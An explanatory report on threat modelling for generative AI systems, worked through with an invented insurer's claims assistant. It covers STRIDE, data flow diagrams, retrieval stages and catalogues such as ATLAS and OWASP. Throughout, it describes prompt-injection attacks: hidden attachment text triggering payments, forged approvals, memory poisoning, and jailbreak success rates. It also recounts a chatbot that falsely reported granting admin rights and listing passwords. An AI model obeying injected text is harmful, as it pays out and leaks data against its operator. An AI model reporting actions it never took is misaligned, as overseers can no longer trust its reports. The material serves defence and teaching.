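# Iterative threat modelling for generative AI systems

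## What a threat model is, and the example used throughout

Threat modelling is a structured way of working out what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what to do in response. It began in software security and has since spread to vehicles and building automation. Adam Shostack's *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) dates much of the important early work to Microsoft between roughly 1999 and 2012. The practice produces a threat model, which describes the system, the threats to it and the planned response. Teams try to start while the design can still change, because fixes cost less early in a system's life than late, according to *SEC01-BP07 Identify and prioritize risks using a threat model* (2022) from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

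### Four questions

Shostack developed four questions between 2006 and 2014 that now organise much of the practice of threat modelling. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a 2020 statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, words them slightly differently in *What is threat modeling?*, as follows:

1. *What are we working on?* The team describes the system, often with a data flow diagram, which is a drawing of the parts and of the data that moves between them.
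2. *What can go wrong?* Shostack chose plain words on purpose. Technical staff tend to get caught up in arguing over what counts as a threat, and people without security training can answer this version.
3. *What are we going to do about it?* A team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else, for instance an insurer. It can also decide not to build the risky feature.
4. *Did we do a good enough job?* The team checks its work, and the answer may send it back to the start.

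The fourth question makes the work iterative only when the team answers it with evidence from outside the document. In Shostack's account, it began as a largely mechanical check of whether there was a diagram, whether the team had found some threats, and whether anyone had filed tickets. A team could answer yes and stop there. In *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* (November 2024), AWS splits the question into checking the controls through testing and checking the process through a retrospective and fresh reviews when the system or the known threats change. A bad answer points to a particular earlier question. If a tester gets in through a component that nobody drew, the team misdescribed the system. If the tester succeeds with an attack that nobody listed, the list of threats was too short. If a planned defence fails, the team has to go back to question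 three.

The Manifesto's signatories accordingly value "continuous refinement over a single delivery". They also added the word "enough", which Shostack's own version lacks, to help organisations new to the practice. Shostack sees the benefit for beginners but thinks the word distracts from longer-term questions, such as whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer problems over time.

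### The claims assistant

The example used throughout this report is an invented insurer that has built an assistant for small claims. The assistant reads claimants' emails and attachments, retrieves policy documents, remembers past cases, looks up customer records, sends email, and pays up to £500 without human approval. It is built around a large language model that the insurer rents from a supplier. The model continues text by taking in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), predicting a likely next token, appending it and repeating.

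When an email arrives, ordinary software around the model assembles the model's input, known as the prompt. The software combines the insurer's standing instructions, such as a rule to pay only what the policy covers, with the email and the text of its attachments. It then searches the insurer's document store for relevant policy clauses and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). To give the model memory, the software saves notes on past cases and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. The model therefore receives a single block of text written by several parties.

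The output is text too, but the surrounding software treats some of it as a request to use a tool. If the model produces a correctly formatted payment request, the payment system makes the payment, and the tool's reply goes back into the prompt for the next step. An agent is a system whose model output triggers actions through tools, often over several steps. AWS's *Threat modeling for generative AI applications* advises teams to begin by defining how much autonomy they will give the model and its agents. The £500 limit partly defines the claims assistant's autonomy, but the insurer has set no comparable limit on what the assistant may email, or to whom.

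### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | In the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Anything the threat model sets out to protect | Money, customer records, correct claim decisions |
| Threat | Something that could go wrong and harm an asset | A payment that is not due |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that could let a threat come about | The model may obey text in an attachment |
| Attack surface | All the points at which someone can influence the system or take something out of it | Inbox, document store, memory, tool replies, outgoing email |
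| Entry point | One such point | The inbox |
| Trust boundary | A place where data or instructions pass between parts that the team trusts to different degrees | The step at which attachment text joins the insurer's own instructions |
| Threat actor | A person, group or system able to bring a threat about, described by goal, access, knowledge and resources | A dishonest claimant |
| Control | A measure that prevents a threat, limits its damage or detects it | The £500 limit |
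| Threat inventory, or threat list | The maintained list of threats to one system, each with its actor, entry point, harm, rating, controls and status | A list whose first entry is T1, below |

Usage varies more than a table suggests. The glossary of security terms kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than twenty definitions of *threat* from NIST's own publications. Most describe a circumstance or event that could do harm, but one defines a threat as the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, which other practitioners would call part of a risk rating. This variation lends some support to Shostack's preference for asking what can go wrong.

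Harm can be accidental. NIST defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger, and its entry for *threat source* covers accidental triggering as well as deliberate exploitation. An honest claimant whose badly scanned invoice leads the assistant to read £40 as £400 therefore belongs in the insurer's threat model. For deliberate attackers, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) uses the headings goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, which are close to the four attributes in the table.

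NIST's entry *attack surface* covers the points where an attacker can try to enter a system, affect it or extract data from it, so the assistant's attack surface includes its outgoing email as well as its inbox. Assets include more than money and files. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists customer trust and privacy as intangible assets.

"Trust boundary" is the most awkward of these terms. Microsoft uses it for a line between areas with different levels of trust, but practitioners often mean the area itself. *What's your definition of 'trust boundary'?*, a discussion on the Threat Modeling Connect forum, cites a 2024–2025 survey in which 72% of organisations used trust boundaries and 64% of people defined one as a group of things that share the same level of trust. Shostack dropped "trust" from the term in the new edition of his textbook because some learners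 got stuck on what trust meant, as he explains in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. For the claims assistant, it is more useful to treat the boundary as a line, because the team needs to know exactly where a stranger's text meets its own.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection attacks that meeting point. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, published by OWASP, a non-profit that issues software security guidance, defines it as a vulnerability in which prompts alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. In direct prompt injection, a user types input that makes the model depart from its operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. OWASP points out that the text need not be visible to people. White letters on a white page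 work if the software extracts them.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a case very close to the insurer's in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into an input such as a web form, and the database runs them. Engineers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the typed text as a command. Language models offer no equivalent guarantee, because however developers label the attachment, the model processes instructions and data alike as tokens from which to predict the next one.

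David C accepts that attacks become harder when developers train models to give priority to their operator's instructions, or when they mark outside text as data. He has less faith in filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the attack. He thinks the problem may never go away entirely, so designers should limit what a misled model can do. If a system has tools, he advises designers to assume that the attacker has direct access to the tools and to ask what the worst outcome would be.

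### Three reasons to adapt the practice

Much of ordinary threat modelling carries over to AI. AWS notes that the language model is only one part of a larger application, where familiar threats such as stolen credentials still apply. But in *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (February 2026), Microsoft argued that three characteristics of AI systems call for a different approach.

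One is that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so a team has to reason about a range of behaviour, including rare and severe outcomes, instead of a single path through the code. One failed attack on the insurer's system is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. Microsoft adds that models perform unevenly across languages and dialects. Even without an attack, a claimant who writes in Welsh might get a worse decision than one who writes in English.

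Models are also biased towards following instructions because developers optimise them to be helpful and compliant, and the prompt mixes instructions with data by default. A dishonest claimant can therefore exploit the same tendency that makes the assistant useful to an honest one.

The remaining reason is that one error can spread through an agent's tools and memory, because the agent can call other software, store information and start further processes. A successful injection can stay in memory after the message that carried it is gone. Microsoft security researchers have found companies using this for advertising. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages that, when clicked, are meant to plant an instruction in the user's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers counted over 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. In the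 claims assistant, a planted note that a certain repair firm's invoices need no checking could affect many later claims.

These arguments are based on how the systems work, and Microsoft overstates one contrast it draws from them when it describes traditional threat modelling as assuming that a team can mitigate risks completely. In its own guidance on conventional design review, Microsoft says that security is not all or nothing and that a partial mitigation is much better than none. AI changes how much risk remains after the team has done sensible work, and how hard that risk is to predict.

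### T1, the first threat

AWS writes each threat as one sentence with five parts: a threat source, with certain prerequisites, can take an action, which leads to an impact, negatively impacting named assets. "Threat source" here corresponds to the threat actor, and the prerequisites include the actor's access. In that form, the insurer's first threat reads:

> T1: A dishonest claimant with an open claim and the ability to email attachments to the claims inbox can send an attachment containing hidden instructions that the assistant follows, which leads to a payment of up to £500 that is not due, negatively impacting the insurer's money and the correctness of its claim decisions.

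Similar formats appear outside the AWS article. In Microsoft's design-review guidance, a threat description includes nearly the same content: the actor, any preconditions, what the actor does, and the consequences for assets and users. Documentation for a newer AWS tool, which uses a software agent to draft the threats, keeps the five parts and adds a severity rating from Low to Critical.

T1 is more specific than AWS's own examples. Both of those begin with a threat actor who has access to a public-facing application, without specifying who that is or why they would attack. The actor in T1 is "a dishonest claimant with an open claim", so a tester knows to start outside the insurer, with an email account and no login.

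AWS suggests adding attack steps, at least for the highest-priority threats. In one possible attack for T1, the claimant opens a small claim and attaches a repair invoice with an invisible line stating that a manager has approved payment of £480. The software extracts all the text, visible or not, and adds it to the prompt. The model treats the line as an instruction from the insurer and produces a payment request. No employee sees the request because the sum is under £500.

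By AWS's standard, each threat should ideally have at least one control that prevents it and one that detects it. To prevent T1, the insurer could have software outside the model refuse any payment that lacks an approval in the claims database, because text in an attachment cannot create an approval there. To detect T1, the insurer could log each payment and the text that preceded it. It should also log failed payment requests, since David C expects attackers to need several tries to get an injection right. The £500 limit reduces the loss from each successful attack but does not stop a claimant from trying again with another claim.

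David C also describes a stricter rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. The assistant would then lose its payment tool as soon as it opened a claimant's attachment. That would stop T1, but it would also end the automatic payments that the insurer built the assistant to make.

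### The cycle

The team works on T1 and related threats in rounds, or test cycles. It first establishes how the system actually runs, including how the software assembles prompts, because design documents tend to be simplified. It then maps the attack surface, identifies who might use each entry point and why, and lists the threats in statements like T1. Next, testers try to make the system fail as an attacker or a careless user would, a practice called red teaming. They repeat each attempt because outputs vary, and they record every result relevant to a threat as a finding, including failed attacks. The team uses the findings to revise the list, fixes what it can and tests again. Few dispute that these steps belong together, but practitioners start at different points. AWS starts with the architecture and its business context, whereas Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* puts the assets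 first and the architecture second.

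## Starting from the system diagram

One approach to threat modelling starts with a diagram of the system as it actually runs. The team then asks the same set of questions about every part of it. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues explained that Microsoft worked this way because a team that only brainstorms will list the threats its members happen to remember. Their example is a system that collects sales figures from a company's sales force. Standard questions about each data flow led them to an attack that their earlier discussion had missed, in which a salesperson submits the same genuine figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii. The attack was well known, but nothing in the description of the system had reminded them of it.

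A diagram also helps a team find faults between components. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer with access to files, stored passwords and the command line. They point out that a model's refusal of a dangerous request doesn't help if the software that reads the reply drops the refusal. An agent can therefore be unsafe even when each component is correct. Microsoft observes something similar about AI systems in general, though without figures.

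Starting from the diagram is also practical, because most engineers can at least draw what they have built. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, admits that the company's advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers, who were reluctant to say so.

### Data flow diagrams

A data flow diagram has four kinds of element. External parties are people and systems outside the team's control. Processes are running code, and stores are data at rest, such as files and databases. Flows are arrows that show where data moves. Security teams add trust boundaries as dotted lines. According to Shostack, a typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements, and the company chose this notation because it is easy to understand and so many attacks involve data moving through a system.

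Hernan and colleagues offer rules for checking a diagram. Every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. Data must pass through a process to get from a person to a disk. Anything on the far side of a trust boundary should appear as an external party, because an attacker need not use the software the team wrote for honest users.

Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr (2006) warned in *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* that informal diagrams may leave out entry points that exist in the code. Microsoft's process therefore included checking the final diagram against the final code. For a system built on a language model, the team can also record some complete prompts from real use and trace each passage back to an element on the diagram. If a passage has no source there, the diagram is missing a flow.

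### STRIDE, element by element

Most teams take their questions about such a diagram from STRIDE, a set of six threat categories that Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) described for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. The paper appeared in an internal journal and was not public for more than a decade, according to Shostack & Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. *stride chart* (Shostack, 2007) shows that each category is the violation of a property that a secure system should have. For each category, the table lists questions for the claims assistant and the elements to which Microsoft applied the category.

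| Category | Property violated | Question for the claims assistant | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Can someone pose as a claims handler? | External parties, processes |
| Tampering | Integrity | Can someone alter a policy clause in the document store? | Processes, stores, flows |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Can someone cause a payment and plausibly deny it? | External parties, processes, stores that hold logs |
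| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Can a claimant obtain another customer's records? | Processes, stores, flows |
| Denial of service | Availability | Can someone flood the inbox so that honest claims wait? | Processes, stores, flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Can a claimant use the insurer's power to pay? | Processes |

The last column turns the list of categories into a procedure. Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard had analysed recorded security flaws and found that certain threats cluster around certain kinds of element. Microsoft's engineers could then take one element at a time and consider only the categories that usually apply to it. Even so, there can be many combinations to check. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) diagrammed a business system that reads customers' emails and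 writes market reports. It has 2 external parties, 10 processes, 7 stores and 27 flows, which makes 166 combinations of element and category, not counting any questions about logs.

The categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* gives the example of an attacker who gains extra privileges and then uses them to tamper with data. A threat in the wrong category is still on the list, and Hernan and colleagues advise against worrying too much about the terms.

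### What the diagram must add for AI

*Security Threat Modeling* (Sion, Yskout and colleagues, 2020) notes that an ordinary data flow diagram cannot show whether a system treats data as data or as code. This gap matters more for AI than for most software, because a language model may treat anything in its prompt as both. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* therefore advises teams to draw the flow of instructions and actions as well as data.

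The team should start with prompt assembly, which Microsoft regards as a security boundary. A single box labelled "AI" would hide this step, so the team should draw the software that builds the prompt as a separate process, with an arrow for each source of text. The diagram should also note whether the software shortens, summarises or reorders the text. If the claims assistant summarises a long email before adding it to the prompt, a claimant's words may look like the insurer's own notes.

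The diagram needs one arrow into the assistant's memory and one out of it. The team labels the first with who can cause the assistant to save a note and whether the note keeps a label naming its source, and the second with which later prompts will include the note. Without those details, the diagram would show only the insurer's own software using the memory, even though a stranger may have written much of its contents.

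For each tool, the team writes down what the tool can do, with whose privileges and within what limits. A danger may come from a combination of tools, and the team could miss it by reviewing each one separately. OWASP describes a combination that Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta, in which a system takes in text that an attacker controls, can reach sensitive data and can send data out. The claims assistant has all three because it reads incoming email, can access customer records and can send email.

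Finally, the diagram should show where the system enforces human approval. "Payments over £500 need approval" could be a sentence in the model's standing instructions or a check in the payment software. Text in an attachment might lead the model to ignore the instruction, but it has no effect on the check. The team also has to find out whether the limit applies to each payment or to each claim. If it applies to each payment, someone could avoid approval for a £960 claim by splitting it into two payments of £480.

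In *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis*, Faily, Scandariato, Shostack and colleagues (2020) warn that adding detail to the diagrams endangers the simplicity that led people to adopt them. Hernan and colleagues draw one overview and separate detailed diagrams, which is a reasonable compromise. The insurer can show the whole assistant on one page and prompt assembly on another.

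### The five stages of retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation deserves its own detailed diagram. OWASP divides it into five stages, each with its own trust boundary. The questions below are based on the threats OWASP lists.

| Stage | What happens | What to ask at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Software collects the source documents | Who can add or edit a document? |
| Indexing | Software splits the documents into passages and stores each with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning | Who can write to the index, or read from it, directly? |
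| Retrieval | A query, often based on the user's own text, fetches the closest passages | Is this user entitled to these passages? |
| Augmentation | Software inserts the passages into the prompt | Could a passage act as an instruction? |
| Generation | The model produces its output from the enlarged prompt | Where does the output go, and could it carry private text or a harmful link? |

At ingestion, an attacker only has to get text into the collection, which they can do without using the assistant. If outside brokers can upload policy documents to the insurer's store, every broker's account is an entry point. Indexing creates a second copy of the material, with its own weaknesses. Someone with write access to the index can change what the assistant retrieves without altering the source documents, so a review of those documents would not reveal the change. Someone who can only read the index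 may be able to reconstruct the original text from the embeddings.

Retrieval often loses the permissions that applied to the original documents. A private claimant might then get an answer based on terms that the insurer negotiated with a corporate client. Deleting a document also does not automatically remove its passages from the index, so a withdrawn policy could still affect decisions on claims.

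OWASP also asks what happens when a stage fails. If the search returns an error and the assistant continues anyway, the model will assess the claim from its general knowledge of insurance, and an attacker could trigger that failure on purpose. It is safer for the insurer to make no payment until the search works again.

### The claims assistant's diagram

The claims assistant's diagram shows three groups of people: claimants, claims handlers, and the staff and brokers who maintain policy documents. The payment and email systems belong to other teams, so they also count as external parties. The assistant has six processes: a mail reader, a retriever for policy clauses, a prompt builder, the model, a tool dispatcher that carries out the model's requests, and a memory writer that saves case notes. The stores are the standing instructions, the policy documents and their index, the case notes,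 the customer records, the claims database and a log.

The model runs on its supplier's machines, but the team draws it as a process so that all six questions apply to it. The team also draws a boundary between the model and the insurer because every prompt carries customers' data out of the company. For the other boundaries, the team can reuse three questions that Zhang and colleagues asked about OpenClaw: what attacker-controlled data crosses the boundary, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the data and the operation.

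| Boundary | What an outsider may control | What can follow | Component in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Sender's name, message, attachments | The assistant opens or changes a claim | Mail reader |
| Prompt assembly | Attachment text, some policy passages, some notes | The model follows a stranger's instruction | Prompt builder |
| Memory | Text that ends up in case notes | Decisions on later claims change | Memory writer |
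| Tools | Output that a stranger's text has influenced | Payments, emails, record look-ups | Tool dispatcher |

Flows that never cross a boundary also need some attention. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare assistant, treats them as secure, while Hernan and colleagues would give them less effort but not ignore them. Memory is a good reason to side with Hernan and colleagues, because a planted note travels from the insurer's store to its prompt builder without leaving the company.

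T1, the hidden instruction in an attachment, enters through the inbox, mixes with the insurer's instructions at prompt assembly and causes harm at the tool boundary. Zhang and colleagues classify untrusted text in a prompt as tampering, while the resulting payment looks more like elevation of privilege. The team can choose either category, but the route matters more because they can put a control at any of those three points.

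Suppose the team then checks the diagram against the way people work. The design documents show handlers logging in to the claims database to approve disputed payments. In practice, some handlers email their approval to the claims inbox, and the assistant records it for them. The diagram therefore needs a new arrow from the tool dispatcher to the claims database. The main control planned for T1 was to refuse any payment without an approval in the database, but the assistant's ability to record approvals undermines it, because text in an attachment can make the assistant create one.

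The same discovery leads to the second threat. Spoofing is one of the two categories that apply to external parties, and Kohnfelder and Garg already listed forged email as an example in 1999. When the team reaches "claims handler" on the diagram, it has to ask how the assistant knows that a message comes from one. If the answer is that it reads the name at the top, the list gains an entry:

> T2: A person outside the insurer who knows a claims handler's name and the claims inbox address can forge an email in which the handler appears to approve a claim. This leads to a payment of up to £500 that is not due, which loses the insurer money and makes its claim decisions less accurate.

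In T2, the assistant does what a handler's email should make it do, but the email is not from a handler. The attack needs no hidden text, and the assistant follows the insurer's instructions, so training the model to resist injection would not solve the problem. The insurer could prevent T2 by removing the assistant's permission to write approvals and accepting them only from handlers who have logged in to the claims database. It could detect attempts by notifying handlers of every approval made in their name.

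The third threat comes from repudiation, which Kohnfelder and Garg described as performing an illegal operation without the ability to be traced. In many older systems, a record of who logged in and what they did would go a long way. In the claims assistant, the account that makes every payment belongs to the assistant, so such a record would lead back to the insurer's own software. What investigators need is the text that the model had in front of it:

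> T3: A dishonest claimant whose text has led to a payment from an insurer that keeps no record of what each prompt contained can deny any part in the payment, which leads to investigators being unable to trace it or find others like it, negatively impacting the insurer's money and the correctness of its claim decisions.

Microsoft recommends logging prompts and context and attributing each action to specific inputs, tools or data sources. For retrieved material, OWASP recommends recording which passages the system used and which documents they came from, with a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does). Even a full log only narrows the search, because it shows what the prompt contained but not which sentence led the model to pay. To test a passage's influence, investigators could rerun the prompt several times without it. The log also stores customers' private data in another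 place, so the team has to apply the questions about tampering, disclosure and availability to the log too.

### How well the approach does on AI systems

Zhang and colleagues provide the most substantial test of categories drawn from a diagram. They applied STRIDE at OpenClaw's trust boundaries to derive five categories of weakness, then wrote rules for two source code scanners. They developed the rules on 229 published security advisories for OpenClaw and tested them on 217 others, which they collected after finishing the rules. With the new rules, one scanner found 66.8% of the test cases, up from 21.7% with its commercial rule set. The other found 75.1%, up from 13.8%.

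This success was partly due to the 229 earlier advisories from the same project, which showed the researchers what its faults look like. The rules also produced many false alarms on live code. The researchers left out repudiation because they were looking for coding errors, so an insurer that used their five categories would miss T3.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues obtained a less favourable result when they applied three threat modelling methods to the email-reading business system and compared the output with OWASP's ten main risks for language model applications. All three methods use some form of data flow diagram. The one that relied on STRIDE did not identify prompt injection, although the system reads emails and PDFs from outside the company. The other two, which add lists of AI attacks, identified it in all four of the AI processes the researchers examined.

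This suggests that a good diagram cannot make up for questions that leave out the threat. However, the evidence comes from a single system and depends on how the researchers matched one vocabulary to another. The STRIDE-based method did include "evasion", meaning input that alters a model's behaviour, which is close to prompt injection. The researchers say they left out matches that were not clear enough.

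### STRIDE-AI and its chatbot test

A team can reinterpret STRIDE's six categories instead of adding AI attacks to them. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) does this within a six-phase assessment that runs from defining the scope to penetration testing and a report. (Mauri and Damiani used the same name for a different method in 2021.) Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz divide an AI system into five layers: user interface, application, model, infrastructure and data sources. Other layered maps, such as MAESTRO, use a similar principle.

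Their threat modelling has four steps. The team maps the flow of data and marks "probabilistic trust boundaries", goes through the adapted categories at each boundary, draws attack trees that break an attacker's goal into steps, and chooses controls by risk score. In the adapted categories, tampering becomes data or model poisoning, and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing a model's safety training. Repudiation becomes loss of provenance, which fits T3 well. Spoofing becomes impersonation of a model, for instance by a fake service that records users' prompts. T2 is impersonation of a person, so a team that used only the new definitions could miss it. It would do better to keep the original six categories and treat the new ones as additional examples.

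Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customers' emails. Using the method, they identified those emails as a critical route for attack. They then wrote 50 attack prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each one three times, for 150 runs. A run counted as a success if the model left its intended scope, revealed its standing instructions or produced prohibited content. They then stripped markup from retrieved documents, enclosed retrieved content in tags marking it as a user's email, and tested again.

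| Type of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak (a typed request to drop the rules) | 70% | 10% |
| Payload splitting (an instruction in scattered pieces) | 90% | 20% |
| Context manipulation | 80% | 15% |
| Role-play escalation | 85% | 20% |
| Indirect injection through documents | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

The baseline is the same chatbot before the two changes, so the comparison shows that it resisted these attacks better with two common defences than without them. It does not show that STRIDE-AI finds more threats than ordinary STRIDE or a published list of attacks, because nobody assessed the chatbot with another method. A team following OWASP's advice on prompt injection could well have made the same changes.

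Each type of attack had 30 runs, but rates of 75%, 85% and 15% do not correspond to whole numbers of runs, or of prompts if the ten prompts are counted instead. Rounding to the nearest five would explain this, but the paper does not mention any. It is also unclear why direct jailbreaks fell from 70% to 10%, since both changes, as described, apply to retrieved content and not to what a user types. The paper also does not report any attempt to rewrite the attacks to get around the new defences, as a real attacker would. The fall in success rates is too large to be explained by rounding, but 15% is the success rate of one set of attacks, not an estimate of the remaining risk.

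One of the paper's examples also shows why tools belong on the diagram. A malicious email told the chatbot to make a customer an administrator and print the user database, and the chatbot replied that it had done so, with a list of names and passwords. The paper describes no tool that could change anyone's rights and no connection to a user database, so the model may have made the reply up. With a diagram of the chatbot's tools and data stores, a team could tell within minutes whether there had been a serious breach or the model had invented the reply.

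### Harms outside the six categories

Critics object that a team can put every STRIDE question to every element and still overlook some of the worst things an AI system does. For example, a claimant who writes in Welsh may get a worse decision than an English speaker would. Nobody has posed as anyone else, altered data or gained privileges, so each element passes. STRIDE can also miss an insulting letter or an invented policy clause that the model produces unprompted. Microsoft notes that traditional threat models often overlook bias, overreliance and persuasive but wrong answers. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) similarly says that STRIDE does not easily bring out the particular risks of fact-checking systems. When Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked seven developers to rate the three methods, all three scored lowest on threats involving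 people, though the developers had only read a report of the results.

Defenders of the diagram reply that the categories were never meant to be final. Microsoft's list reflected the kinds of flaw for which the company issued updates, and Shostack expected other organisations to extend or replace it. Kohnfelder and Garg's original paper had a section on threats outside the six categories, including software from a trusted supplier that sends users' details back without their permission. Others have since added categories, such as the A in *ASTRIDE* (2025) for attacks specific to AI agents.

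An extra letter for attacks would not help the Welsh-speaking claimant, because there is no attacker. The insurer would need a different kind of question, such as whether an output could be wrong or unfair for some group of people, and who would notice. The diagram can help the team work out who would notice. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want threat models to record where flawed output can travel and who is responsible for checking it, and a team can mark both on the diagram. On the insurer's diagram, a letter refusing a claim goes from the model to the claimant without passing through an employee. A payment log would not reveal the error either, since a refused claim produces no payment. The team can see from this that it should sample refusals as well as payments. But the diagram would not show the team that it should compare Welsh with English. For that, it needs claims data or someone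 who knows the claimants.

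## Starting from catalogues of known attacks

A team can also start with a long list of attacks that other people have carried out or demonstrated, then remove those that cannot happen in its own system or would do no harm there. This leaves a fairly short list. OWASP recommends this approach in its AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI security.

The best argument for starting from a catalogue is that researchers have found attacks few teams would guess from a diagram. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes one experiment in which as few as five documents planted in a collection of more than 10,000 corrupted the targeted answers over 90% of the time. In another, attackers who could only send queries to an agent planted entries in its memory with 98.2% success. These rates come from laboratory experiments and may not carry over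 to an insurer's system, but the experiments show that both attacks are possible.

Deletions are also easier to check than omissions. When a team strikes out a threat, the entry stays on the list with a reason beside it, so a colleague can dispute the decision and the team can reopen it when the system changes. There is no such record for a threat the team never thought of. The comparison by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues supports starting from a catalogue, since only the methods with lists of AI attacks identified prompt injection.

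Striking out threats that don't apply also saves money. OWASP gives the example of model inversion, an attack that reconstructs training data from a model's answers. A company whose training data is not sensitive doesn't need to defend against it, yet the guide reports many cases of organisations paying for protection against threats that did not matter to them.

### The main catalogues

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of how attackers go after AI systems. ATLAS lists techniques, such as poisoning an agent's memory, and groups them by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage of the attack. It extends ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. The May 2026 release has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Fourteen of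 the tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a substitute model to practise on.

ATLAS is most useful for working out the sequence of an attack, from first access to harm. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw this way to find chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on. In T1, a claimant can word the hidden text in many ways, but every version has to end in a payment request, so a control at that step covers them all. MITRE has also begun turning the catalogue into rehearsals, and the first scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots (*Secure AI v2 Release*, 2026).

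OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is much shorter, and its main use is to tell a team what to look at first. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than is safe
4. Supply chain risks
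5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption, or runaway use of computing resources
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect retrieval
10. Improper output handling, or passing on a model's output without checking it

According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the categories carry over from 2025, but eight of them have changed position. Hidden context exposure, formerly called system prompt leakage, now covers any background text that an attacker can get the system to reveal.

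Earlier editions were based only on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection kept first place despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The low number is weak evidence that the attack is rare. An insurer that pays £480 on a doctored invoice may never notice, and if it does, it has little reason to report the case to a public database. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement (2026), thinks judgement and records agree most clearly on excessive agency.

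For agents, OWASP has two further catalogues. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, is another short list for setting priorities and includes goal hijacking and rogue agents. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), whose full title is *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations*, is better suited to working through a design. It describes 17 threats, with attack scenarios and countermeasures for each, and sorts them with a "taxonomy navigator" of six questions:

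1. Does the agent decide for itself which steps to take?
2. Does it rely on stored memory?
3. Does it act through tools?
4. Does it rely on authentication?
5. Does it need people to do its work?
6. Does it work with other agents?

Each "no" removes a group of threats. The claims assistant gets a "no" only on the last question, which removes three threats, including rogue agents. The team can also remove attacks through generated code from the tools group, because the assistant has no tool that runs code. OWASP numbers its threats T1 to T17, independently of the insurer's numbering. OWASP's T4, for example, is resource overload. The document omits most retrieval problems, which the LLM Top 10 covers, so a team whose agent retrieves documents needs both.

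NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, is mainly useful for its definitions, such as when a supplier and a customer need to mean the same thing by "poisoning". NIST published a new edition in 2025, but OWASP's agentic guide still lists the 2023 edition, so a team that borrows a term should note which edition it used.

According to OWASP, the 2026 LLM Top 10 includes mappings to ATLAS, NIST and the agentic Top 10, so teams do not have to reconcile all these vocabularies themselves.

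### Mapping the attack surface

A catalogued attack applies only if an attacker can reach the part of the system it targets, so the team maps the attack surface. It lists the entry points layer by layer, from the model outwards. For each one, it records everyone who can write to it, including people whose text other software copies there. It then records which prompts that text enters and which tools, data and decisions those prompts affect. OWASP also advises naming an owner or supplier for each part.

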